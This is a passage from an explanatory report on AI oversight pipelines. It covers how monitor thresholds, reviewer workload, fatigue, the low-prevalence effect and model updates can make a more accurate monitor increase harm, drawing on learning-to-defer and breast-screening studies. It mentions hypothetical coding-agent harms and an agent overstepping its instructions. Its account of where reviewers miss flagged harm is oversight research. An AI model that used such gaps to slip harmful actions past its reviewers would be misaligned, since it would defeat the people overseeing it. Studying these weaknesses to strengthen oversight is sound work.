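The second situation is *label noise*, where some of the recorded answers are wrong. The researchers took a dataset with 100 image categories and gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of them. Neither model could do better than chance on those categories. The first model's confidence there was low, so the simple rule wasted deferrals on images that the second model was no better at classifying. The same thing happened on another dataset where 60% of the labels were wrong. AI oversight may waste reviews in a similar way if a monitor sends a reviewer many actions whose harmfulness nobody can settle.

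The third is *distribution shift*, where the cases a system handles differ from its training data. The researchers trained both models on 50 or 25 common categories with 500 images each, and on rare categories with 50 images each. They then tested the models on equal numbers of images from every category. The larger model did better on the rare categories, but the smaller model's confidence was a poor guide to when the larger model would do better.

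In all three situations, the researchers could do better by training a small extra network to predict how the two models would compare on a case. One version learned to find cases that the first model got wrong and the second got right. The network saw only the first model's output, so the second model didn't have to run on every case. Training the network required examples with known answers from both models, and the researchers used 5,000 or 10,000, depending on the dataset. Even then, it sometimes learned patterns that failed on new images. Developers of oversight pipelines may have far fewer harmful examples. Anthropic's test of its two-stage classifier, for instance, included only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions.

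### Why a perfect harm detector can be a poor router

A monitor in an oversight pipeline usually estimates how likely a case is to be harmful, but the optimal routing rule depends on how much better the flagged route would handle the case than the default route. These two quantities can differ even if the monitor's estimates of harm are always accurate.

Suppose a coding agent produces 100 harmful actions. Half are commands that would delete important files, and half are code changes that contain a security hole. Flagged actions go to the user for approval. Unflagged commands run in a sandbox that prevents some of the damage. Colleagues read unflagged code changes before release but skip flagged changes that the user has approved.

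| Harmful actions | Number | Share stopped on default route | Share stopped on flagged route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion commands | 50 | 30% | 90% |
| Insecure code changes | 50 | 80% | 40% |

The user easily recognises a dangerous deletion but often misses a security hole, which the colleagues are better at finding. To keep the example simple, assume that none of the monitors raises false alarms and that review costs nothing. The number of harmful actions that do damage then depends on which type the monitor flags:

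| Monitor | Catch rate | Damage from deletions | Damage from insecure code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Flags only deletions | 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Flags only insecure code | 50% | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Flags every harmful action | 100% | 5 | 30 | 35 |

Two of these monitors have a catch rate of 50%, but one lets through more than four times as much harm as the other. Replacing the monitor that flags only deletions with the perfect detector doubles the catch rate and raises total harm from 15 to 35. The perfect detector is still better than no monitor, so a developer who compared it only with an unmonitored agent would see nothing wrong.

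The result depends on the user being worse than the colleagues at finding security holes. If the user stopped 85% of the insecure changes, the perfect detector would let through 12.5 harmful actions on average and would be the best of the four. Having colleagues also read the approved changes would remove the problem.

### Can better information make things worse?

One might object that a more accurate monitor can increase harm only if the developer uses it badly, because it gives the developer better information that they are free to ignore. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much each route's performance varies within the harmful cases and within the harmless ones.

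Suppose first that a case's expected harm on a given route depends only on whether the case is harmful or harmless. If the routes themselves stay the same, total harm then depends only on the monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate. A monitor's *trade-off curve* (usually called the ROC curve) shows the catch rate it achieves at each false-alarm rate as the developer moves the threshold. If the new monitor's curve is at least as high as the old one's everywhere, the developer can always match the old results.

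For example, suppose the old monitor catches 80% of harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the new one catches 90% at the same rate. The developer could use the new monitor on a random 88% of cases and flag a random 5% of the rest. The overall catch rate would be 0.88 × 90% + 0.12 × 5%, or about 80%, with the false-alarm rate still at 5%. Nobody would want to run a monitor this way, but because it is possible, the new monitor's best setting must be at least as good as the old monitor's setting. In the earlier example where a higher catch rate raised the total from 30 harms to 38, the best choice with either monitor was to flag nothing, which gave 20 harms. The objection is right about such cases, because the new monitor is worse only when its threshold is badly chosen.

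The coding example is different because the routes' performance varies among harmful cases. Suppose the monitor that flags only deletions gives insecure code the same low scores as harmless actions. It can catch half of the harmful actions with no false alarms, but catching more requires flagging harmless actions at the same rate as insecure code, so its AUROC is 0.75. The perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and its ROC curve is at least as high at every false-alarm rate.

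A score that perfectly reflects the chance of harm is 1 for every harmful action, whether it is a deletion or a security hole. With that score alone, the developer can flag all the harmful actions, none of them or a random share. Total harm is 35 if the developer flags them all and rises towards 45 as the flagged share falls. Flagging harmless actions as well would not reduce the total, so no threshold brings it down to 15, the total with the less accurate monitor.

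The perfect detector separates harmful actions from harmless ones better, but it doesn't separate deletions from insecure code. The old monitor did so by accident, because it failed to recognise insecure code. If the developer kept both monitors and flagged only the actions that both flagged, total harm would return to 15. So the objection is correct if the developer keeps all the information the old monitor provided, but not if "better information" means only a better trade-off curve, because the curve doesn't measure differences among harmful cases.

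Even a developer with both monitors needs to know that colleagues find more security holes than users do. Otherwise, flagging every harmful action would seem the obvious choice. The objection also assumes that the reviewer performs equally well however many cases arrive.

This kind of reversal requires two conditions. First, either the flagged route must handle a substantial group of harmful cases worse than the default route does, or review must have a cost or limit that makes some flags much more valuable than others. Second, the old monitor must have found mostly the cases that the flagged route handles well. The two conditions could plausibly occur together, because an older monitor and a hurried reviewer may both be good at noticing obvious harm. How often they do in real pipelines is unknown.

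### Self-defeating improvements

Wu and colleagues studied a related failure, self-defeating improvements, in systems where one model's output becomes another model's input. They count only damage that remains after the developers retrain the dependent models. This rules out the simplest explanation, that a dependent model was still adjusted to the old model's mistakes.

They divided the second model's error, beyond that of an ideal system, into three parts:

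second model's excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

- *Upstream error* is what would remain even if the second model made the best possible use of the first model's output. It can rise if the first model's own test rewards the wrong things.
- *Approximation error* arises because the second model is of a limited kind, such as one that can only draw straight boundaries. It can rise if the improved output requires a more complicated boundary.
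- *Estimation error* arises because the second model learns from limited data. It can rise if the improved output takes more examples to learn from.

An improvement to the first model can increase any of the three. One of Wu and colleagues' examples of upstream error closely resembles the perfect harm detector. A model might become better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, and a second model that uses its output to identify breeds would then do worse. They also described systems in which two models feed a third. If the developer improves one of the two until its output matches the other's, the third model may lose useful information. A team with two monitors could cause this problem by improving one monitor until it duplicates the other.

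Wu and colleagues' main experiment used a system that might be part of a self-driving car. The first model compares the pictures from two cameras and estimates the *disparity* of each point, which is how far it shifts between the pictures. Nearby objects shift more, so the system can use disparity to build a three-dimensional view, where other models detect cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues originally trained the disparity model to reduce errors in depth, then trained a new version to reduce errors in disparity, which its test also measured.

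They used two detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, and retrained them for each disparity model. The table shows the disparity model's average error, where lower is better, and the detectors' average precision, where higher is better. The last column shows the detectors' results with the true disparities.

| | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
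| Disparity error | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The improved model made car detection slightly worse with both detectors. It made pedestrian detection much worse with one detector and left it almost unchanged with the other, although the second detector lost about two points on a test that viewed the scene from above. Perfect disparities would have helped greatly in every case, so accuracy was still worth pursuing. Detection got worse because the new model's error fell only for points within 20 metres. For points farther away, where most of the cars were, the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2.

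Pedestrian detection got worse for another reason. Wu and colleagues trained the detectors on people at all distances but tested them only on people within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. The noisier data on distant people probably made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby people, the new disparity model improved the results from 30.53 to 34.20 with Point-RCNN and from 44.10 to 46.14 with Frustum PointNet. The pedestrian result could therefore be fixed without changing the disparity model, whereas the loss in car detection probably came from the disparities themselves.

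Most improvements to a component help the system. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, people corrected the output of each part of an image-captioning system. Before any corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the list of detected activities lowered this to 57.1%, because the next component could not always make sensible sentences out of the corrected words. Correcting the list of objects raised it to 69.1%, and correcting every component raised it to 86.9%.

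### Training a system with several reviewers

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding an expert can worsen a system that sends each case to any of several experts, if the system is trained with standard methods. Another expert should never make the ideal system worse, because the system could ignore them. This is a version of the "better information cannot hurt" argument, applied to adding reviewers.

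In one test, an image classifier was trained together with simulated experts on different kinds of dog. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the whole system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0% with one standard training method, and from 45.8% to 66.6% with another. The increase was smaller with real human experts. With the first method, going from 2 experts to 8 raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% on one dataset and from 1.3% to 3.4% on another.

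The cause is that these methods reward the system during training both for the correct answer and for every expert who was right, and the shares for all answers and experts add up to a fixed total. An answer with probability η of being correct has a target share of η / (1 + A), where A is the sum of the experts' accuracies on that case. Suppose one answer is 90% likely to be correct and its only rival 10%. With a single expert who is right 80% of the time, the two answers' target shares are 0.50 and 0.06. With 20 such experts, A is 16 and the shares shrink to 0.053 and 0.006. The better answer still has the larger share, but the margin is so small that the classifier has trouble learning the difference.

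Liu and colleagues proposed giving credit to only one correct expert per case, the one that the system currently scores highest. With this change, the error rate in the dog test fell slightly, from 42.1% with 4 experts to 41.3% with 20. But on one of the datasets with human experts, the error rate under the first method still rose from 1.2% to 2.0% as the number of experts grew from 2 to 8.

These experiments add experts to a system that learns to classify and route at the same time, so they are not direct evidence about raising a monitor's catch rate. Companies that add reviewers to a finished monitor would not have this exact problem. But the experiments do show that a system that can ignore an expert may not learn when to do so, which weakens any argument that assumes a new monitor or reviewer will be used ideally.

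Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found a flaw in the remedy too. When several experts are right about a case, giving credit to only one of them pushes down the scores of the others. An expert whose score starts slightly higher stays ahead, and the system may never learn to use a specialist who is needed only for rare cases. In a simulation of this, the system trained with Liu and colleagues' method never chose the specialist on cases that both experts got right.

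Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's chance of being right separately, so that experts no longer compete with one another or with the possible answers during training. In the same simulation, their system chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. They also trained an image classifier with 32 simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. Their system was right on 91.9% of images, compared with 90.8% for a classifier with no experts. The system trained with Liu and colleagues' method was right on 85.9%, about five points worse than the classifier with no experts.

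## How reviewers change when more cases are flagged

The optimal rule for deferring compares how well two routes would handle a case, and treats the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. But that accuracy may depend on how many other cases the monitor flags and how many of those flags are false. If so, a new monitor can change r₁, the harm from a flagged harmful case, even though nobody has changed the flagged route. Mathematical models show what would happen if reviewers behaved in certain ways, and the experiments described after them test how people actually behave.

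### An alarm and a person as two detectors

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI, in cockpits and power-plant control rooms where an automatic alarm alerts an operator, who decides whether anything is wrong. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the operator as two detectors with noisy information about the same system. The noise is partly correlated, so a reading that misleads the alarm often misleads the operator too.

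Their analysis uses signal detection theory, which describes a detector with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the detector can tell harmful cases from harmless ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence the detector needs before it responds "harmful". A monitor's threshold is its criterion, and moving the threshold does not change the monitor's sensitivity.

Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and the operator together, and concluded that designers could make the pair much more effective by accounting for the operator's workload when they set it.

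An example shows how the best threshold can change. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and that letting one through is as bad as blocking 15 harmless ones. With a strict threshold, the monitor catches 60 harmful actions and raises 99 false alarms. With a loose one, it catches 80 and raises 495. The reviewer upholds 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones. The table counts each blocked harmless action as 1 and each harmful action that gets through as 15:

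| Threshold | Cost if every flag blocks the action | Cost if the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 × 15 + 99 = 699 | 46 × 15 + 5 = 695 |
| Loose | 20 × 15 + 495 = 795 | 28 × 15 + 25 = 445 |

The strict threshold is better for the monitor alone, but the loose one is much better for the monitor and reviewer together, because the reviewer clears most of the false alarms. If the extra flags made the reviewer careless enough to uphold fewer than about 69% of the true flags under the loose threshold, the strict one would be better for the pair too.

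A more accurate classifier can also be a worse partner than a less accurate one. In a model from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, a person sees a classifier's answer and its confidence, and either accepts the answer or solves the problem personally. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the problem costs λ. If the person's own answers are right with probability a, a rational person accepts when the classifier's confidence is at least

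a − λ / (1 + β)

In the main experiments a was 1, λ was 0.5 and β was 1, so the person accepted answers with at least 75% confidence. Making the classifier more accurate on cases where its confidence stays below 75% doesn't help, because the person ignores those answers. On an artificial dataset built to show this, training a simple classifier for the pair's payoff reduced its accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654.

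On real data, however, the new training method did worse. Bansal and colleagues tried two kinds of classifier on four datasets, and the method lowered the average payoff in all eight combinations when they scored decisions against the true answers. The payoff implied by the classifier's own confidence usually rose, which shows that this confidence could be misleading. The most accurate classifier is not necessarily the best partner, but a better one may be hard to find.

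### Limited time for review

A reviewer who never makes a careless mistake can still run out of time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of cases sent for review, L is the time each needs and C is the time available. If a monitor raises 400 flags a day and each takes three minutes to review properly, the team needs 20 hours. A team with 16 hours can review only 80% of the flags to that standard. With 500 flags, it can review 64%. It must leave the others unread or spend less time on each.

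Naito presents this limit as a hypothesis and has not fitted it to data, so it cannot be used to predict how many mistakes an overloaded team would make. L also includes the work of responding to a case, such as writing a software patch, so a monitor that finds more real harm could take up more of the team's time even if it raised no more flags.

When harm continues while a case waits for review, delay alone can make extra flags dangerous. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social platforms, where reviewers can read very little of what people post. It cites Facebook's spring 2023 figures of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

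In one model, reviewers always judge posts correctly, but posts wait in a queue. Suppose a team can review 100 posts an hour. If the monitor flags 90 an hour, the team can keep up. If a new monitor flags 110, the queue grows by 10 an hour, and after ten hours a newly flagged post must wait about an hour. Harmful posts stay online while they wait, so they do more damage, including those the old monitor would also have flagged. An agent's command would not cause this problem if it could not run until someone approved it.

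Lykouris and Weng criticise the common practice of sending every post with a borderline harm score to a reviewer. A borderline score does not always mean a review would be useful. If all posts of one kind are very slightly harmful, a reviewer learns little from reading another. If most posts of another kind are harmless but a few are vicious, a review can be valuable even though the average post is clearly acceptable. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust for how many posts are already waiting for review.

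Their alternative compares the harm a review could prevent with the delay it would cause. Suppose that 30% of posts of some kind do 1 unit of harm for each hour online, the other 70% do 1 unit of good, and all of them attract readers for 10 hours. Without a review, the best policy is to keep them all, which loses an average of 0.3 units per post each hour compared with perfect judgement, or 3 units over the 10 hours. The rule multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and compares the result with the number of similar posts in the queue. With a weight of 2, it sends a new post for review only if fewer than 6 are waiting.

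Lykouris and Weng proved that the average loss from relying only on AI or only on people can grow in proportion to ℓ, the longest time a post can stay visible. With their rule, the average loss grows no faster than √ℓ for a given number of post types, so a hundredfold increase in ℓ makes the guaranteed limit on losses ten times larger.

Extra flags have one benefit that the harm formula leaves out. The platform learns which posts are harmful only from human reviews, so a review can improve later decisions. A second version of the rule prioritizes posts whose labels would be especially informative, but allows only one of them in the queue at a time so they don't use up the reviewers' time.

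Sending a flag to one reviewer can also prevent that reviewer from taking another. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that assigns batches of cases when each reviewer can handle only a certain number. It estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right on each case. A solver then looks for the assignments that minimize expected errors, weighting missed fraud and false alarms differently.

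Suppose two reviewers can take one case each, with these chances of being right:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90% | 85% |
| Reviewer B | 80% | 40% |

Giving case 1 to A, who is better at it, leaves B with case 2 and produces 1.3 correct decisions on average. Giving case 1 to B and case 2 to A produces 1.65. If the monitor flagged only case 1, A should review it. When the monitor also flags case 2, B should review case 1 instead, so the review of case 1 gets slightly worse even though neither reviewer is any less able.

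Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated teams of nine fraud analysts working with a classifier. DeCCaF reduced the average cost of mistakes by 8.4% compared with other methods. It can learn from records in which only one analyst judged each case, and a manager can change the workload limits without retraining it. But the simulated analysts were as accurate on their last case as on their first, so the experiment modelled limited time but not tiredness.

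### Models of fatigue

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that a person's accuracy changes during a session, rising as they warm up and later falling as they tire. Their system, FALCON, tracks how many cases the person has handled, since each new case will affect their accuracy on those that follow.

If n is the number of cases handled so far, the simulated accuracy is

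w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(n / n_peak)² during the warm-up, and

w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(n − n_mid)]) afterwards.

Here w₀ is the starting accuracy, w_peak is the highest, and w_base is the level it falls towards. The warm-up ends at n_peak, half of the later decline has happened by n_mid, and k controls how steep the decline is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' sample curves, accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% and falls towards 50%. In a session of 200 cases, it would peak after 5 cases, then fall to about 73% after 100 and nearly 50% after 150.

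FALCON learns by trial and error when to send a case to the person and when to let the AI decide, while keeping the number of human decisions within a set range. On four image collections, it was more accurate than existing methods at every division of work tested between AI and person. It also worked with simulated people whose fatigue curves were not in its training data.

These experiments show the value of planning for fatigue if people tire in the way the simulation assumes. Zhang and colleagues took the general pattern of fatigue from psychological research but did not measure it in people using their system. The simulated person gains nothing from a short break and is equally accurate on easy and hard images.

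Turan applied the same idea to a monitor for coding agents, using the 125 actions that the three simulated reviewers had labelled. Turan also labelled the actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones that should have been blocked. The actions included ambiguous requests, such as installing a software package, and disguised attacks, such as an encoded command to delete files. Simple rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the others.

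Turan then simulated a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on n, the number of actions reviewed so far:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the number of actions that the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviewed, 60% at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the monitor's threshold and recorded how many of the 83 actions that needed approval or blocking got through:

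| Reviewer capacity (C) | Best share of actions to flag | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if all actions are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If everything is flagged at a capacity of 25, about 60 of the 125 actions reach a reviewer who catches only one dangerous action in five. Flagging 64% of the actions lets some dangerous ones run unreviewed, but leaves the reviewer more alert to the dangerous ones that are flagged.

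This result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, not from measurements of people. Turan says so clearly and proposes a study with human reviewers. The exact percentages also depend on one person's labels and on an unusually difficult set of actions, two-thirds of which were dangerous.

In Turan's model, extra flags increase harm when the reviewer uses up attention on low-risk actions before the dangerous ones arrive. Adding one more flag at the end of the session could never increase harm, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of dangerous actions, while an unflagged action always runs. Flagging more would also not increase harm in this model if the reviewer could see all the actions at once and start with the highest risk scores. This would be practical for a safety team reading records after the fact, but not for a user who has to approve each action before the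 agent can continue.

Turan's table describes changes to one monitor's threshold, so it does not show that a more accurate monitor would be dangerous.

### When real targets are rare

Evidence from real work suggests that people review less carefully when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The examiners have less time because of a personnel rule, not because they receive more applications, but the effect is what one would fear from a rushed reviewer.

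Psychologists have studied the rarity of real targets much more thoroughly. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people who look for an object in a series of images miss it far more often if it seldom appears, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments have raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more by changing only how often the target appears. In an oversight pipeline, the relevant frequency is the share of flags that are correct, because the reviewer never sees unflagged cases.

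Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which the target appeared in 1–30% of images and searches in which it appeared in about half. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well people could tell targets from other objects. It had a large effect on the criterion, which is how much evidence they needed before reporting a target. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1).

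A change in criterion alone can greatly increase misses. With a sensitivity of d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion, a reviewer upholds 84% of true flags and 16% of false ones. If the criterion rises by 0.75, the reviewer upholds only 60% of true flags and 4% of false ones, so the share of true flags the reviewer misses rises from 16% to 40%. If nearly all the flags are false, the reviewer's overall accuracy still improves, and a manager who tracks only accuracy would not notice the extra misses.

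The true average effect may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. They found no clear difference between novices and professionals.

The effect was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. A person who keeps hearing that there was no target comes to expect none. Reviewers of AI flags may seldom learn whether they were right, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback could exaggerate the danger. In some sorting tasks, withholding feedback reverses the effect, and people include more doubtful items in a category as it becomes rarer. A reviewer who behaved this way would uphold more false flags instead of dismissing more true ones.

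Very rare kinds of target may be especially easy to miss. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-search game in which 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. They also had far less practice at recognising the rarest items, so players' expectations are unlikely to explain the whole difference. A reviewer of AI flags could likewise miss an unusual kind of harm, even if a large share of all flags were correct.

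Trained professionals miss rare targets too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. The comparison is part of the evidence that experts are also prone to the low-prevalence effect, but the two settings differed in other ways, including whether a real patient's care depended on the answer.

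Some experiments have found no such effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when they were rare. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy. If so, reviewers might still catch obvious harms reliably, however rare, and the danger would be greatest for harms that take careful judgement to recognise.

The low-prevalence effect is difficult to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

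*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this remedy on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 25 of 250 displays contained a T. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays, all containing a T, and told the students afterwards where it was. This raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. These students then found more of the original 25 targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The other students received the extra displays in a single block, half of them with targets, and improved by a similar amount.

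In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the added displays. Airport security services already insert fictitious weapons into images of real bags, mainly to train and assess staff. An AI developer could similarly mix known harmful cases into a reviewer's queue, but Becker and colleagues' results suggest the added cases would need to resemble the harms the reviewer might actually encounter.

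### False alarms and missed alarms

Visual search experiments usually have no alarm. Research on alarms distinguishes *compliance*, how readily people respond when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, how much they trust it when it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, which is sometimes called the cry-wolf effect. Missed events tend to reduce reliance, so people check more for themselves. In an oversight pipeline, lower compliance would raise r₁ because reviewers would dismiss more true flags. Greater reliance would raise d₁ because people would look less carefully at unflagged cases.

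Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested an aircraft collision alert on student pilots. Each pilot used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a small traffic display for planes on a collision course. Twelve pilots used an alert with a neutral threshold. Another twelve used one with a lower threshold, which missed fewer conflicts but raised more false alarms. The first two rows of the table describe the simplest form of the alert, and the last two describe the pilots' performance:

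| | Neutral threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts the alert caught | 36 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| False alarms | 10 of 34 | 16 of 34 |
| Pilots' sensitivity (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Error in the joystick task | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The pilots did better at both tasks with the lower threshold. With a neutral criterion, their sensitivity scores would correspond to catching about 83% and 95% of conflicts. When the joystick task was easier, pilots responded more slowly to the alert that gave more false alarms, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. The delay may have helped by giving the planes' paths more time to become clear. The higher catch rate also let pilots spend less time watching the traffic display.

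This is good evidence that more false alarms do not always make people worse reviewers. Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that the size of the improvement is hard to explain, and the two groups contained different people. The alert with the lower threshold was also slightly more sensitive. More importantly, about half of the planes were on a collision course, and about 70% of the alerts were correct even with the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that the benefit would hold when real events are very rare and most alerts are false, which is usually the case for an AI monitor.

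An alert with a middle level for uncertain cases gave no general improvement in either experiment, and with the neutral threshold it slightly worsened performance on the joystick task. Showing a reviewer the monitor's confidence may therefore be less helpful than it sounds, at least when the reviewer is busy with something else.

### Updates that surprise people

People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it, and an update can invalidate what they have learned. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this in an online game. Paid workers judged whether objects were defective with help from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as being wrong about every blue square.

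For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for an answer sure to be right and break even. Accepting every answer earned nothing on average. A worker who always knew when Marvin was wrong could average 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through 150 rounds, Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the new Marvin made only mistakes that the old one would also have made, and the workers' scores improved. For another group, it made some new mistakes. These workers scored lower than those who kept the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the pattern of its mistakes again.

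The rewards help explain why a better AI did so much damage. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would have earned only 0.2 cents more per object after the update. But suppose all the mistakes were new and a worker kept trusting Marvin as before. The worker would accept Marvin's answer for 80% of objects, and it would be right for 65% of objects and wrong for 15%. Average earnings would fall from 3.2 cents per object to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

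A reviewer of AI flags could make the same mistake. A reviewer who has learned that the monitor's warnings about network access are nearly always false may keep dismissing them after an update makes them reliable. However, the game was designed to penalize misplaced trust heavily, and a reviewer who judges each flag on its merits would have less to relearn. The workers also saw the result of every decision, which let them notice the change. A reviewer without such feedback might take longer to adjust.

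Retraining a model in the ordinary way often introduces new mistakes. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tests, a model that predicted deaths in hospital improved its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.77 when trained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, but it was wrong on 60% of the cases that the earlier model had got right. Penalizing new mistakes during training made updates less disruptive, often with little loss of accuracy at first.

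### When a better monitor makes the reviewer better

The low-prevalence effect can also work in a better monitor's favour. If the monitor raises fewer false alarms, a larger share of its flags are correct, and the reviewer has more reason to take each one seriously. Whether this happens depends on how the developer achieved the higher catch rate. The table again assumes 100 harmful cases among 10,000:

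| Monitor | True flags | False flags | Total flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 70 | 198 | 268 | 26% |
| Old monitor with a lower threshold | 85 | 594 | 679 | 13% |
| New monitor, same false-alarm rate | 85 | 198 | 283 | 30% |
| New monitor, half the false-alarm rate | 85 | 99 | 184 | 46% |

All three changes raise the catch rate from 70% to 85%. Lowering the threshold halves the share of flags that are correct, while a new monitor with the same false-alarm rate raises that share slightly. A new monitor that halves the false-alarm rate reduces the workload by almost a third, and nearly half of its flags are correct.

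The possible benefit is large. Suppose the false flags had made the reviewer as cautious as in the earlier example, upholding 60% of true flags and 4% of false ones. With the old monitor, this reviewer stops 42 harmful cases and blocks about 8 harmless ones. If switching to the last monitor in the table returned the reviewer to a neutral criterion, they would uphold 84% of true flags and 16% of false ones. They would then stop 71 harmful cases and block about 16 harmless ones. A reviewer who stayed as cautious as before would stop only 51 harmful cases with the new monitor, so 9 of the 29 additional cases stopped would come from the monitor alone and the other 20 from the reviewer's change in criterion.

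Becker and colleagues' experiment supports this in part. Students found more targets when targets became more common, but the increase from 10% to 25% came from added displays, not a better monitor. Nobody has shown that reviewers of AI flags would respond as strongly as in the calculation. The harmful cases that only the new monitor finds may be harder to recognise, so a reviewer who is more willing to uphold flags may still dismiss them.

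## Breast-screening studies in which people judge the AI's flags

In breast screening, specialists have judged thousands of an AI's flags on real cases, and later diagnoses show which flags were correct. Many countries use *double reading*, in which two specialists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) and each decides whether to *recall* the woman for more tests. If they disagree, one or more specialists make the final decision, a step called *arbitration* or consensus. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall.

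Two readers find more cancers than one, but they also recall more healthy women. Arbitrating their disagreements keeps unnecessary recalls down. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reviewed two years of these disagreements at one UK screening unit. The arbitrators considered 815 women and recalled 312, of whom 40 had cancer.

If an AI replaces one of the two readers, it acts as a monitor and the arbitrators act as its reviewers. This closely resembles an AI oversight pipeline, except that a human also reads every mammogram and can flag it. If neither reader flags a woman's mammogram, she follows the default route and goes home until her next screening. That route has almost no safeguards, so a missed cancer stays hidden until it causes symptoms or shows up on the next mammogram.

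In the harm formula, d₁ is therefore close to 1, so even arbitrators who dismiss most of the AI's additional correct flags would usually improve the result. So screening is a good place to look for lost gains, but a system that got worse is less likely to be found there.

### Most of the AI's extra detections disappeared at arbitration

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. The UK screens women every three years, and the researchers counted every breast cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. These included cancers found at that screening, *interval cancers*, which were diagnosed before the next screening, and *next-round cancers*, which were found at the next screening. The AI, made by Google, could not process the mammograms of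 about 9% of the women, for reasons such as breast implants. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained, of whom 723 had cancer.

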